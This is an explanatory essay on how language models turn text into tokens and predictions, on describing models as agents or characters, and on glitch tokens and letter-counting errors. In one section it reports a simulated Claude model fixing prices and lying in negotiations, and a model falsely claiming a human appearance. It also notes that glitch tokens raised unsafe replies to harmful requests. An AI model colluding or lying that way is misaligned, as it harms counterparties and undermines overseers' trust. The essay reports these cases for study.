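# Where agent and character descriptions of language models break down

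## How language models produce text, and how they are described as agents and characters

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each fragment in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is such a network inside a program that feeds it a conversation and turns its predictions into replies. People predict what an assistant will write much as they would predict what a colleague will say. They say that it thinks the file is missing, or that it wants to please, and guess its next answer from there. These guesses are often good, and hardly anyone works through the computation instead.

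Language models sometimes go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with beliefs or personality. For example, the software may have split a word into awkward pieces, or the prompt may have lacked a marker. Recognising these cases requires some knowledge of how the models work and how people describe them.

### From a message to a reply

Suppose a user types "What country is south of Rwanda?" into a chat window that runs gpt-oss-120b. This model is now well behind the frontier, but it is easy to follow a message through it because OpenAI released its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and published its dimensions in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

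Before the network runs, the program wraps the question in a chat template, a set of markers that show where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. OpenAI's template has five roles, and when instructions conflict, the model learns to put system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. Other labels separate the model's reasoning from its tool calls and from the answer meant for the user. The template ends by opening a message in the Assistant's name, which the network fills in to produce the reply.

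Next the program splits the whole text, markers included, into tokens, which are fixed, numbered fragments of text. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to text because translation systems with vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words handled other words badly. The vocabulary starts as the set of single characters. An algorithm counts all adjacent pairs of symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many rounds as the designer chooses. For example, if the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", four merges produce "r" plus an end-of-word mark, then "lo", then "low", then "er" plus the mark. The word "lower", which was not in the training list, is then split into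 two tokens, "low" and "er" plus the mark.

The procedure chooses every merge by frequency, so grammar and meaning matter only insofar as they affect frequency. A common word ends up as a single unit. The procedure also creates intermediate units that no longer appear on their own in the training text once the merges are complete. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of "safeguar", which was merged into "safeguard" in every instance.

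The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, including the template's markers. The open tokenizers used in the experiments in *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) have vocabularies ranging from 32,016 entries for Meta's CodeLlama to 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3. If no word needs splitting, the question about Rwanda becomes seven numbers, one for each word and one for the question mark.

Each token's number identifies a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of 2,880 numbers adjusted during training, and the full table holds about 579 million numbers. The network does the rest of its computation on these lists and never uses the letters of the words.

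The lists pass through 36 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text (in alternate layers, only from the nearest 128 tokens). A second step then transforms each position separately, using four of 128 blocks of weights, chosen by a small router. The intermediate values are called activations. Researchers search them for features, which are directions or single neurons that respond to a recognisable concept.

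After the last layer, a second table as large as the first converts the list at the final position into 201,088 raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *p*ᵢ is its probability, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them add up to one. Only differences between logits matter: the odds of token *i* against token *j* are exp((*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ) / *T*), so a low temperature stretches the gap between them and a high one shrinks it. With three invented candidates for the first token of the reply, and no others, the figures come out like this:

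| First token | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 5 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| The | 4 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Tanzania | 2 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. (Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead, which is what sampling approaches as *T* goes to zero.) The program then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the network produces a marker that ends the message and it is the user's turn.

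Training has two phases. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. For gpt-oss-120b this took 2.1 million hours of processor time. The result is a base model, which continues any document in a similar style. It is not yet a chatbot, but it can be made to respond like one. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, 2022) explains how. A bare question followed by a bare answer is rare in written text, whereas plays and film scripts are full of named speakers taking turns. So the developer puts a hidden passage before the user's question, in which a person questions "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gets good answers, and the network continues the script.

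Post-training makes this role permanent. Developers train the network on dialogues so that the Assistant's lines become more helpful, accurate or careful. OpenAI used post-training to teach gpt-oss to reason at length before answering, use tools and refuse some requests, and reports that the resulting model has a personality like ChatGPT's. Post-training changes how probable each token is, but the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the rule for sampling from the probabilities stay the same.

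### Agents and characters

None of this helps much in guessing what an assistant will say about Rwanda. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described an alternative, as one of three ways that someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves. From the physical stance, the player works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which would succeed in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player works from the program, assuming that each part does its job, as one predicts that a typewriter bell will ring near the margin. From the intentional stance, the player asks what the most rational move would be, given the goals of chess and the information the machine has. A later wording, quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018), gives the steps for this kind of account, called an agent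 description: one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, and expects it to pursue those desires in light of its beliefs.

Each stance relies on assumptions and fails when they are false. The design stance assumes that nothing has broken. Dennett held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, such as a machine doing nothing because it is not plugged in. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so a weakness in the design can make it fail without warning. Dennett wrote that when people become too unpredictable to treat as rational, we give up the intentional stance and may fall back on a kind of design stance, based on what we have learned of their patterns of response.

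When describing a language model as an agent fails to predict its behavior, the next step is usually to look at how the model was designed, which Dennett calls taking the design stance. For example, a tokenizer that hides the letters of a word from the model is working as its makers intended, so the hardware is not at fault. Dennett's scheme fits language models imperfectly because training, rather than an engineer, produced the weights, and researchers have to find out what the parts do before they can use them to make predictions.

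For Dennett, whether the chess computer "really" had beliefs made no difference to predicting its behaviour. Interpretationism is the stronger view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). Both views depend on how well such hypotheses predict behaviour, which can be measured.

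In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's answers when a decision turns on one unknown yes-or-no fact. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment scored higher. They gave each model 16 prompts per case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From one group of answers they inferred the model's degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the other group. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weak models did much worse, and often required better odds before acting when the same decision was presented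 as a bet. The study covered only one-shot decisions with a clear question, which is not everything people ask of an assistant, but it shows that a strong model's belief is more than a figure of speech, because it can be inferred from some answers and used to predict others.

Shanahan worried that people forget when words like "thinks" are a figure of speech. Saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park is harmless, because nobody then tries to reason with the phone. But language models converse so well that people can start to take the shorthand literally. Shanahan therefore asked readers to distinguish the bare network from the system around it, and to remember that the network predicts likely next words. Predicting "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not, Shanahan argued, amount to knowing where Burundi lies. Some readers took this to mean that language models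 are mere text predictors and could never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* and said that the need for caution lessens as systems gain vision, web access, the ability to run code and perhaps a body. Many current assistants have the first three.

Shanahan's warning is about the proper use of the word "know", and Dennett's stances are about prediction, so one can accept both. A model might answer every geography question as an expert would, and Shanahan could still ask whether "know" was the right verb. Anyone making predictions can still use Shanahan's advice to check a description against the model's mechanism.

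Character descriptions explain a model's output by the beliefs, goals and personality of the character it speaks as. They are looser than agent descriptions because a character, unlike a rational agent, can be vain or muddled. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory to support such descriptions, in which a network learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, during pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, users mostly deal with the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the system does, and the network is something like an author. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think it is safer to attribute goals to the character than to the author. They are unsure how complete the theory is, though they attribute most of the system's strange mistakes to the network's limits.

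### When the description leaks

Programmers call an abstraction "leaky" when the details it hides show through. Joel Spolsky introduced the term in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software, which argues that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction here is a simplification of something much more complicated underneath. For example, TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email, offers complete, in-order delivery, although it runs on top of another protocol, IP, which guarantees neither. A severed cable still stops delivery, and an overloaded network slows it. Another of the essay's examples is closer to language models. Two database queries with the same logical meaning can differ in speed by a factor of thousands, and only the procedure that the query language hides explains why.

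Applied to language models, an abstraction leak is a case where the high-level description predicts wrongly and a lower-level fact that it leaves out explains the result. The trouble is in telling when this has happened. TCP has a specification, so an engineer can say exactly where it fell short. Nobody has specified what "a careful, well-read assistant" implies about the next token, and a failed prediction may only mean that the observer misjudged the character. A leak has to pass a test with three parts:

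1. The character description predicts wrongly.
2. A lower-level fact, about tokens, weights, activations, the prompt template or sampling, predicts rightly.
3. No plausible change in the character's beliefs, aims or mood accounts for the difference.

Without the condition about plausible changes, the test would be too easy to pass, because beliefs are easy to adjust. Dennett observed that when a prediction about a person fails, we first suppose that they did not know something, and only later doubt that they are rational. Smolin and Wilder found the same problem in mathematical form. If any function may connect the hidden belief to the answers, a single number can encode any behaviour. They therefore allowed only simple functions, in which a stronger belief always makes the matching action more likely. Character descriptions need a similar restriction. A belief that an observer adds to account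 for one odd output explains nothing unless it also predicts something else.

The invented figures for Rwanda show how the test works. The description of a well-read assistant predicts the right answer, but at a temperature of 2, about one reply in eight starts with "Tanzania". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the wrong answers to about two in a thousand without changing any weight or logit. At a single temperature, it is a fair summary to say that the character has a lingering doubt that sometimes changes its answer, but it is hard to see how a doubt could come and go with a setting outside the network. The best evidence for a leak generally comes from changing only the lower-level fact and finding that the output changes with it.

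Many wrong or surprising answers are not leaks. Some come from ordinary ignorance. OpenAI gives June 2024 as gpt-oss's knowledge cutoff, so without a browsing tool the model cannot reliably name the winner of the American presidential election that November. The character description correctly predicts this if the Assistant is pictured as a person who has read nothing since June.

A deliberate lie is not a leak either. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was tasked with maximizing a business's profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. The lies served its aim, and an observer who knew that aim could have predicted them.

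The switch to another character is harder to recognise. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This makes no sense for software but would be ordinary for a human shopkeeper. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network, having learned so many human characters, was temporarily writing the Assistant as a human. The prediction failed because it assumed the wrong character, and it can be corrected without any facts about tokens or sampling. Switches like this can be hard to tell from lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, and that models readily start playing a part when a situation is described to them. The same false sentence might then be one character's lie or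 another's honest report, and because both explanations are about characters, neither would make the sentence a leak.

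## Glitch tokens and how they arise

A glitch token is a token that a language model cannot handle normally, usually because it was rare or absent in training. For example, a user types a harmless string, such as a forum username, and the model answers as though the user had typed a different word or nothing.

The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found it by accident after sorting the embeddings of a GPT model's 50,257 tokens into clusters of related words. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same few strings kept turning up, although they were unrelated to the clusters. These strings lay close to the average of all the embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model that uses the GPT-2 vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth closest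 token to that average.

A web search turned up little about the strings, so the two researchers asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". When they asked it to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it returned "182", even after they regenerated the reply. They then prompted a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary at temperature 0. A second round with ChatGPT left 374 problem tokens. The researchers classed about 241 as "merely confused" and the other 133 or so as "truly weird". Many of the confused tokens are pieces of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". GPT-3's responses to the weird ones included invented spellings, insults, evasions such as "I can't hear you" and, for " petertodd", some ominous lines. By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT seemed to have been patched, but the GPT-3 model still responded abnormally.

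### One text for the vocabulary, another for the model

SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are users of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards by posting one number after another. Another member, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there and may be the source of the token " davidjl", according to the blogger Simon Willison. In 2023 GPT-4 still read that token as "jndl" or "JDL". Other glitch tokens, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity", look like code from web shops.

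None of these is a word, but byte-pair encoding merges whatever is frequent in the text it runs on, and a single file can repeat a string often enough to make it a token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to one document, which repeats placeholder Latin, run together without spaces, to show how long a Java variable name can be.

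A strange token does no harm if it appears often enough in training. But developers build the vocabulary from one body of text and may train the network on another. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI built the GPT vocabulary from scraped web pages and then trained the models on more carefully selected text, which may have left out the forum threads and shop code. A username could then have its own token but almost never appear in training.

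Training treats a token's embedding, which is its row in the input table, differently from its row in the output table. (Some models use one table for both.)

The network uses a token's input row only when that token appears in the text, so prediction errors never change the row of a token absent from the training text. That row keeps its starting values, which are typically small, unless the developers use weight decay. Many do, and the row then drifts towards zero because weight decay shrinks weights slightly at each training step.

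Output rows take part in every prediction, because every token needs a logit. The logit of token *i* is the product of its output row *e*ᵢ and the network's final list of activations, *h*. In its simplest form, one training step changes the row like this:

*e*ᵢ ← *e*ᵢ − *η* (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *h*

Here *η* is the step size, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the token, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the token was the right answer and 0 if not. For an absent token *y*ᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes its row away from *h*. All absent tokens get much the same pushes, so their rows end up pointing in a similar direction and their logits become strongly negative.

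When someone types " SolidGoldMagikarp", the tokenizer applies its merge rules and produces the token as usual, but the network then receives a nearly meaningless list of numbers in place of the username. The rest of the request is intact, so the network can still detect that the task is to repeat a string. It can't identify which one because it never receives the letters, and the correct token has a very low logit anyway, so it outputs some other word. This account doesn't explain why that word was "distribute".

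### Finding glitch tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned these traces into a method of detection. It starts from tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as placeholders that the designers reserved and never used. The average of their output rows serves as a reference:

*u* = (1 / *n*) Σⱼ *e*ⱼ

where the sum runs over the *n* reference tokens. Every other token then gets a score, the cosine distance between its output row and the reference:

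*d*ᵢ = 1 − (*e*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*e*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖)

The score is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so a low score is suspicious. For models with a separate input table there is an easier measure, the length (or norm) of the token's input row:

‖*x*ᵢ‖ = √(Σₖ *x*ᵢₖ²)

A length near zero suggests that training hardly touched the row.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens. They wrote three prompts in which any normal token would be the obvious continuation. One prompt describes a device that copies its input and gives about twenty examples, all using the token under test. They counted a token as confirmed if the model assigned it a probability below 1 per cent in all three prompts.

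| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

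They estimate that glitch tokens usually make up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The method tests only 2 per cent of the vocabulary, so it cannot find more than that. In Qwen1.5, four out of five of the tokens tested failed, so the true number is probably higher than the number found.

The first four rows are good evidence that glitch tokens arise from a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL. One of them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is not on the confirmed list for GPT-2 itself. GPT-NeoX has a new vocabulary built from the same text used to train the model, and it has only ten confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has 178.

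OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could also check their scores more directly, by comparing them with the number of times each token occurred in the data. They found a strong correlation over the whole range, from absent tokens to the most common ones. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises some of the other signs that later detectors use. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of tokens with similar embeddings, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next-token predictions most uncertain.

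### A wider definition and a repair

More recent figures are much higher. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token of ten open-weight models and counted 11.86 per cent of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 17.17 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 0.43 per cent in Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size as Llama-3.1-8B.

Much of the difference comes from how a glitch token is defined. Tang and colleagues asked each model to repeat the token, spell it out and give its length in characters, and they counted it as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. About a fifth of Qwen's glitch tokens and a quarter of Llama's failed only on length, and models also miscount the letters of ordinary words. Tang and colleagues reply that over 80 per cent of each vocabulary passes the length test, so the failures must have something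 to do with the particular tokens.

Counting only repetition failures still gives 6.8 per cent for Qwen and 9.1 per cent for Llama. Different criteria for failure probably explain much of the remaining gap between the studies. Land and Bartolo counted only tokens that a model would hardly ever produce, even after many examples. Tang and colleagues asked once and counted anything but an exact copy as a failure. A model that turns "ignty" into "sovereignty" fails Tang and colleagues' test but might well pass Land and Bartolo's.

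The main example is the string "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token. When the prompt contains "fort awesome", with a space, the model describes a library of icons for websites. Without the space, it describes a game about building forts. The model can access what it has learned about the icon library through the two ordinary tokens but not through the single token.

The simplest repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces. This fixed 37 per cent of Llama's glitch tokens, but it also broke nearly 10 per cent of the normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens went up. This happened because the tokenizer builds some useful tokens from glitch tokens. In Qwen, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but without it the tokenizer cannot build "Infrastructure" and splits that word into three tokens.

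GlitchPatch therefore leaves the merge rules alone. After the tokenizer has finished, a lookup table replaces each known glitch token with several normal tokens that spell the same string. There may be dozens of ways to split one string, so a program ranks them with a cheap estimate and tries up to eight on the model. Each gets a score based on twelve test prompts:

*U* = *F* / 12 − 2*L* / *m* − 0.02*a* / 8

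*F* is the number of prompts that failed before and now pass, *L* is the number that passed before and now fail, *m* is the number that passed originally, and *a* is the number of extra tokens. Breaking a prompt therefore lowers a split's score by at least twice as much as fixing one raises it. The best split goes into the table if it scores above 0.05 and passes a few further checks.

On average, this fixed 85.10 per cent of glitch tokens across the ten models. Normal tokens are unaffected because the table does not contain them. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5 per cent of glitch tokens have no alternative split, mostly because they are very short or single bytes. The choice of split matters a great deal, because breaking every glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed only about half of them in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it.

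Three older repairs alter the network instead. GlitchProber, which corrects activations while the model runs, fixed 25 per cent of the glitch tokens in the same comparison. GlitchEdit, which mixes the token's embedding with those of normal neighbours, fixed 58 per cent. GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component that switches on for glitch tokens, fixed 71 per cent.

### Glitch tokens in newer models

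Under the wide definition, all ten models had glitch tokens, which made up 15.80 per cent of DeepSeek-VL2's vocabulary. Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but only the GPT-5 report is clearly about glitch tokens.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the published gpt-oss weights to find tokens with odd embeddings, then tested those tokens on GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary, an extension of GPT-4o's. Asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Evidently the model had learned roughly what the token means but could not reproduce it. Many of the other odd tokens are Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites. GPT-5 translated some of these correctly every time and others never, while Claude 4 made no mistakes. Unlike the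 tokens that weight decay shrinks, these had unusually long embedding vectors. Nobody has fully explained why, and one commenter warned that many factors affect the length.

The GPT-6 citation is a forum bug report about an endless repetition loop, which can have causes other than glitch tokens. The Claude Opus 5 citation, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), involves no glitch token. Hruss thinks the model is completing a user's message that looks unfinished, which is a different mechanism.

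Gambling phrases have also started to appear in replies to people who never typed them. 爱范儿's *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, traces the problem from January 2026, when developers saw Chinese betting advertisements in the output of OpenAI's coding tool. In February, a model printed a string of them instead of calling a tool, with web search off. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem on 25 July, and by mid-August the phrases were appearing in the titles ChatGPT gives conversations.

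The journalists suspect that the advertising tokens in the vocabulary are the cause, which is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation. Training lowers the logits of tokens that never occur, so a model should be very unlikely to produce a wholly untrained token unprompted. Finke's results suggest that GPT-5's training data included some of these phrases, which might make them easier to produce but doesn't explain why they appear in a title about something else.

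### Are these abstraction leaks?

" SolidGoldMagikarp" meets all three conditions for a leak. The character description leads to the wrong prediction, because a careful assistant would copy out a username when asked. Researchers have correctly predicted such failures from the weights before testing for them. Land and Bartolo chose candidate tokens before prompting the models, and Finke used one model's weights to find strings that another model could not repeat.

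Giving the character different traits does not easily explain the failure either. Ignorance doesn't explain it, because people can copy a word without knowing it, just as they copy out passwords. The Assistant could be joking or refusing, but then its decision to do so would have to depend on how the software splits the text into tokens. When Tang and colleagues changed only the split and left the user's text identical, most of the wrong answers became right.

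They found something similar with harmful requests. The models gave unsafe replies to 23.4 per cent of such requests when glitch tokens were inserted, and to 6.1 per cent after the repair. Much of the problem disappears when a lookup table changes a few token numbers, but an observer who saw only the first figure might conclude that the Assistant did not care much about safety.

Not every glitch token is a leak, however. A helpful person who saw "ignty" might also assume a typing error and write "sovereignty", so the character description fits that case well enough. Many of the tokens in the wider count may be like this. The betting advertisements don't fit the character, but they do not meet the second condition until someone shows which lower-level fact produces them.

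The character description is still somewhat useful even with " SolidGoldMagikarp". "I can't hear you" is a sensible reply from someone who heard noise in place of a word. Anyone who knows that the word was lost could predict a reply like that, but knowing which words get lost requires the vocabulary and the weights.

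## Spelling and counting letters

In 2024, chat models became notorious for saying that the word "strawberry" contains two "r"s, when it contains three. Unlike a glitch token, "strawberry" is a common word, and the same models could define it, translate it or use it in a recipe.

The network receives "strawberry" as tokens rather than letters. The tokens are typically "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), and each reaches the network only as a number. *The “spelling miracle”*, an essay on GPT-3, reports that the model's tokenizer turns " mayonnaise" into 743, 6415 and 786. Nothing about 6415 indicates which letters it stands for. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model must have learned that "st" contains no "r", "raw" one and "berry" two, and must then add these up.

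### How models learn to spell

Models nevertheless encode a good deal of information about spelling. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, measured how much of it is in the embeddings. They trained a small network, or probe, to spell a token letter by letter from its embedding alone, using 32,000 tokens for training and 1,000 others for testing. The probe spelled 32.9 per cent of the test tokens perfectly from GPT2-Medium's embeddings and 31.8 per cent from those of RoBERTa-Large, another English model. With random numbers in place of the embeddings, it spelled none. Some of this success came from closely related words in the training set, since a probe trained on "dog" can easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed such words, the GPT2-Medium figure fell to 16.5 per cent.

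Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, studied an easier task, detecting whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate probe for each letter, on equal numbers of tokens with and without it. For the open model GPT-J, the probes reached an average F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 93.7 out of 100, against 48.4 for random embeddings. The strawberry question requires more than this, because a probe can detect that "berry" contains an "r" without detecting that there are two.

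Some of a model's knowledge of spelling comes from grammar. Only about 12 per cent of American English words contain a "y", but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so a model that knows a token is an adverb can infer that it probably contains a "y". Kaushal and Mahowald found that grammar accounts for only part of what the probes recover. Inconsistent splitting of related words probably helps too. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps " dictionary" whole but splits " dictionaries" into " diction" and "aries", and a model that knows how these tokens are spelled can relate the two words. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea by splitting the same text in several ways during pre-training, which improved its models' grasp of spelling.

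Most text offers little help, because writers rarely mention the letters in a word that readers can see for themselves. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, studied how long models take to learn spelling from scattered clues. They made up vocabularies of random strings, gave each string its own token, and trained small models from scratch on 19 tasks. Twelve of the tasks require knowledge of letters, such as deleting every "r" from a sentence or writing it backwards, though none involves counting. Accuracy on these tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. With four-letter strings, the rise came after this many training steps:

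| Model size (parameters) | 8,192 strings | 16,384 strings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | not within 750,000 | not within 750,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into a connected network. Here each link is a learned fact that a token contains a particular letter, and the model starts to generalise once enough links connect. The theory predicts that the delay grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the delay by about 1.41. In the table, the factor is 1.44 for the middle model and 1.36 for the largest.

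Adding a small module that feeds in each token's letters made the rise come earlier, between 20,000 and 110,000 training steps. Without the module, the basic model never learned the letter tasks on real Wikipedia sentences. Commercial models are thousands of times larger and train on far more text, so these results are better evidence about why models learn to spell late than about whether they learn at all.

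### Recalling letters and counting them

A model can fail the strawberry question because it does not recall the letters or because it miscounts them. Recall on its own usually works. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that models spell out tokens with high accuracy but struggle with more complex letter tasks. They also found that the embeddings hold only part of the spelling, and traced the rest to the middle and upper layers, where the ability to spell improves abruptly.

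*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that language models also miscount how often a whole token is repeated, a task that involves no spelling. It attributes these errors to a "routing failure", in which information inside the network does not reach the output.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, nearly removed the recall step by changing only how text is split into tokens, as the repair for glitch tokens does. The word "cat", for example, can be one token, "c" and "at", or three single letters. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,001 letter-counting questions, first with the normal split and then with every character as its own token. Accuracy rose from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent, so errors fell by only about a fifth, although the model no longer had to recall which letters a token contains.

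The unfamiliar split might have confused the model and hidden part of the benefit, but on 20 other benchmarks the models coped with such splits surprisingly well. The figures show how much of their normal performance they kept:

| Model | Random finer split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

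Llama's performance fell by about a fifth with single characters, so the true benefit for letter counting may be more than seven points. Still, the model correctly repeated 92 per cent of oddly split words, so it usually recognised them. The tokenizer therefore probably does not explain most of its counting errors.

Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, reached a similar conclusion with a much larger test. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text and asked seven models to reply with only a number. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89.5 per cent of the time, Llama-3.1-405B 81.2 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B 61.9 per cent. The number of tokens in a string had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.05 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1). Accuracy was more strongly correlated with the string's length (−0.21) and with how often the letter occurred (−0.31),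 and it fell as either increased.

The last correlation may partly reflect guessing. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that tends to answer "1" does well except when a letter repeats. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by writing 10,000 questions with the answers 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers. Small open models from 2024, answering directly, scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1".

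Datta and colleagues also searched for the right answer inside these models. They tracked its lead over the two wrong answers:

Δ = *z*(correct) − mean *z*(wrong)

where *z* is the logit. They computed scores of this kind from the activations at successive layers. They also copied activations from one prompt into another to see which parts of the network raised or lowered Δ. Early and middle layers already contained information about the letters, but a few components in the last two layers pushed the correct number down in favour of a wrong one. Models with 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern as those with 2 billion.

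These small models can therefore lose an answer after doing much of the computation for it. Datta and colleagues also trained probes to read the count from the activations, but that evidence is weaker because a trained probe can do some of the adding up itself. The late drop appears in the network's own logits, so measuring it doesn't require a trained probe.

The tokenizer matters more when the question is where a letter occurs. Uzan and Pinter asked GPT-4o for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence in a word, and it got only about 64 per cent right. Its accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. This correlation (about −0.25) was stronger than for any other property they tested, including word length.

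### Writing the word out

When a model writes "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" before answering, the hyphens separate the letters, so each letter becomes its own token. Because the program feeds each new token back into the network, the attention steps can then pick out each "r" directly. The model has to recall only one letter at a time, with the earlier ones already written down. If it also keeps a running tally, each step adds at most one. A model that answers with a single number has to recall and count the letters in one pass through its layers.

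The final count can be wrong even when the spelling is right. In one transcript in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, a model told to work step by step spelled "strawberry" correctly, reported finding one "R", and then gave a total of two. The model had clearly recalled the spelling, so the error must be in the counting.

Reasoning models write out working like this before they reply. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) report a shopping experiment with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a check within the experiment, they found that a higher reasoning setting improved performance on a standard task that calls for slow, deliberate thought. Letter counting also calls for such thought, so reasoning probably helps there too.

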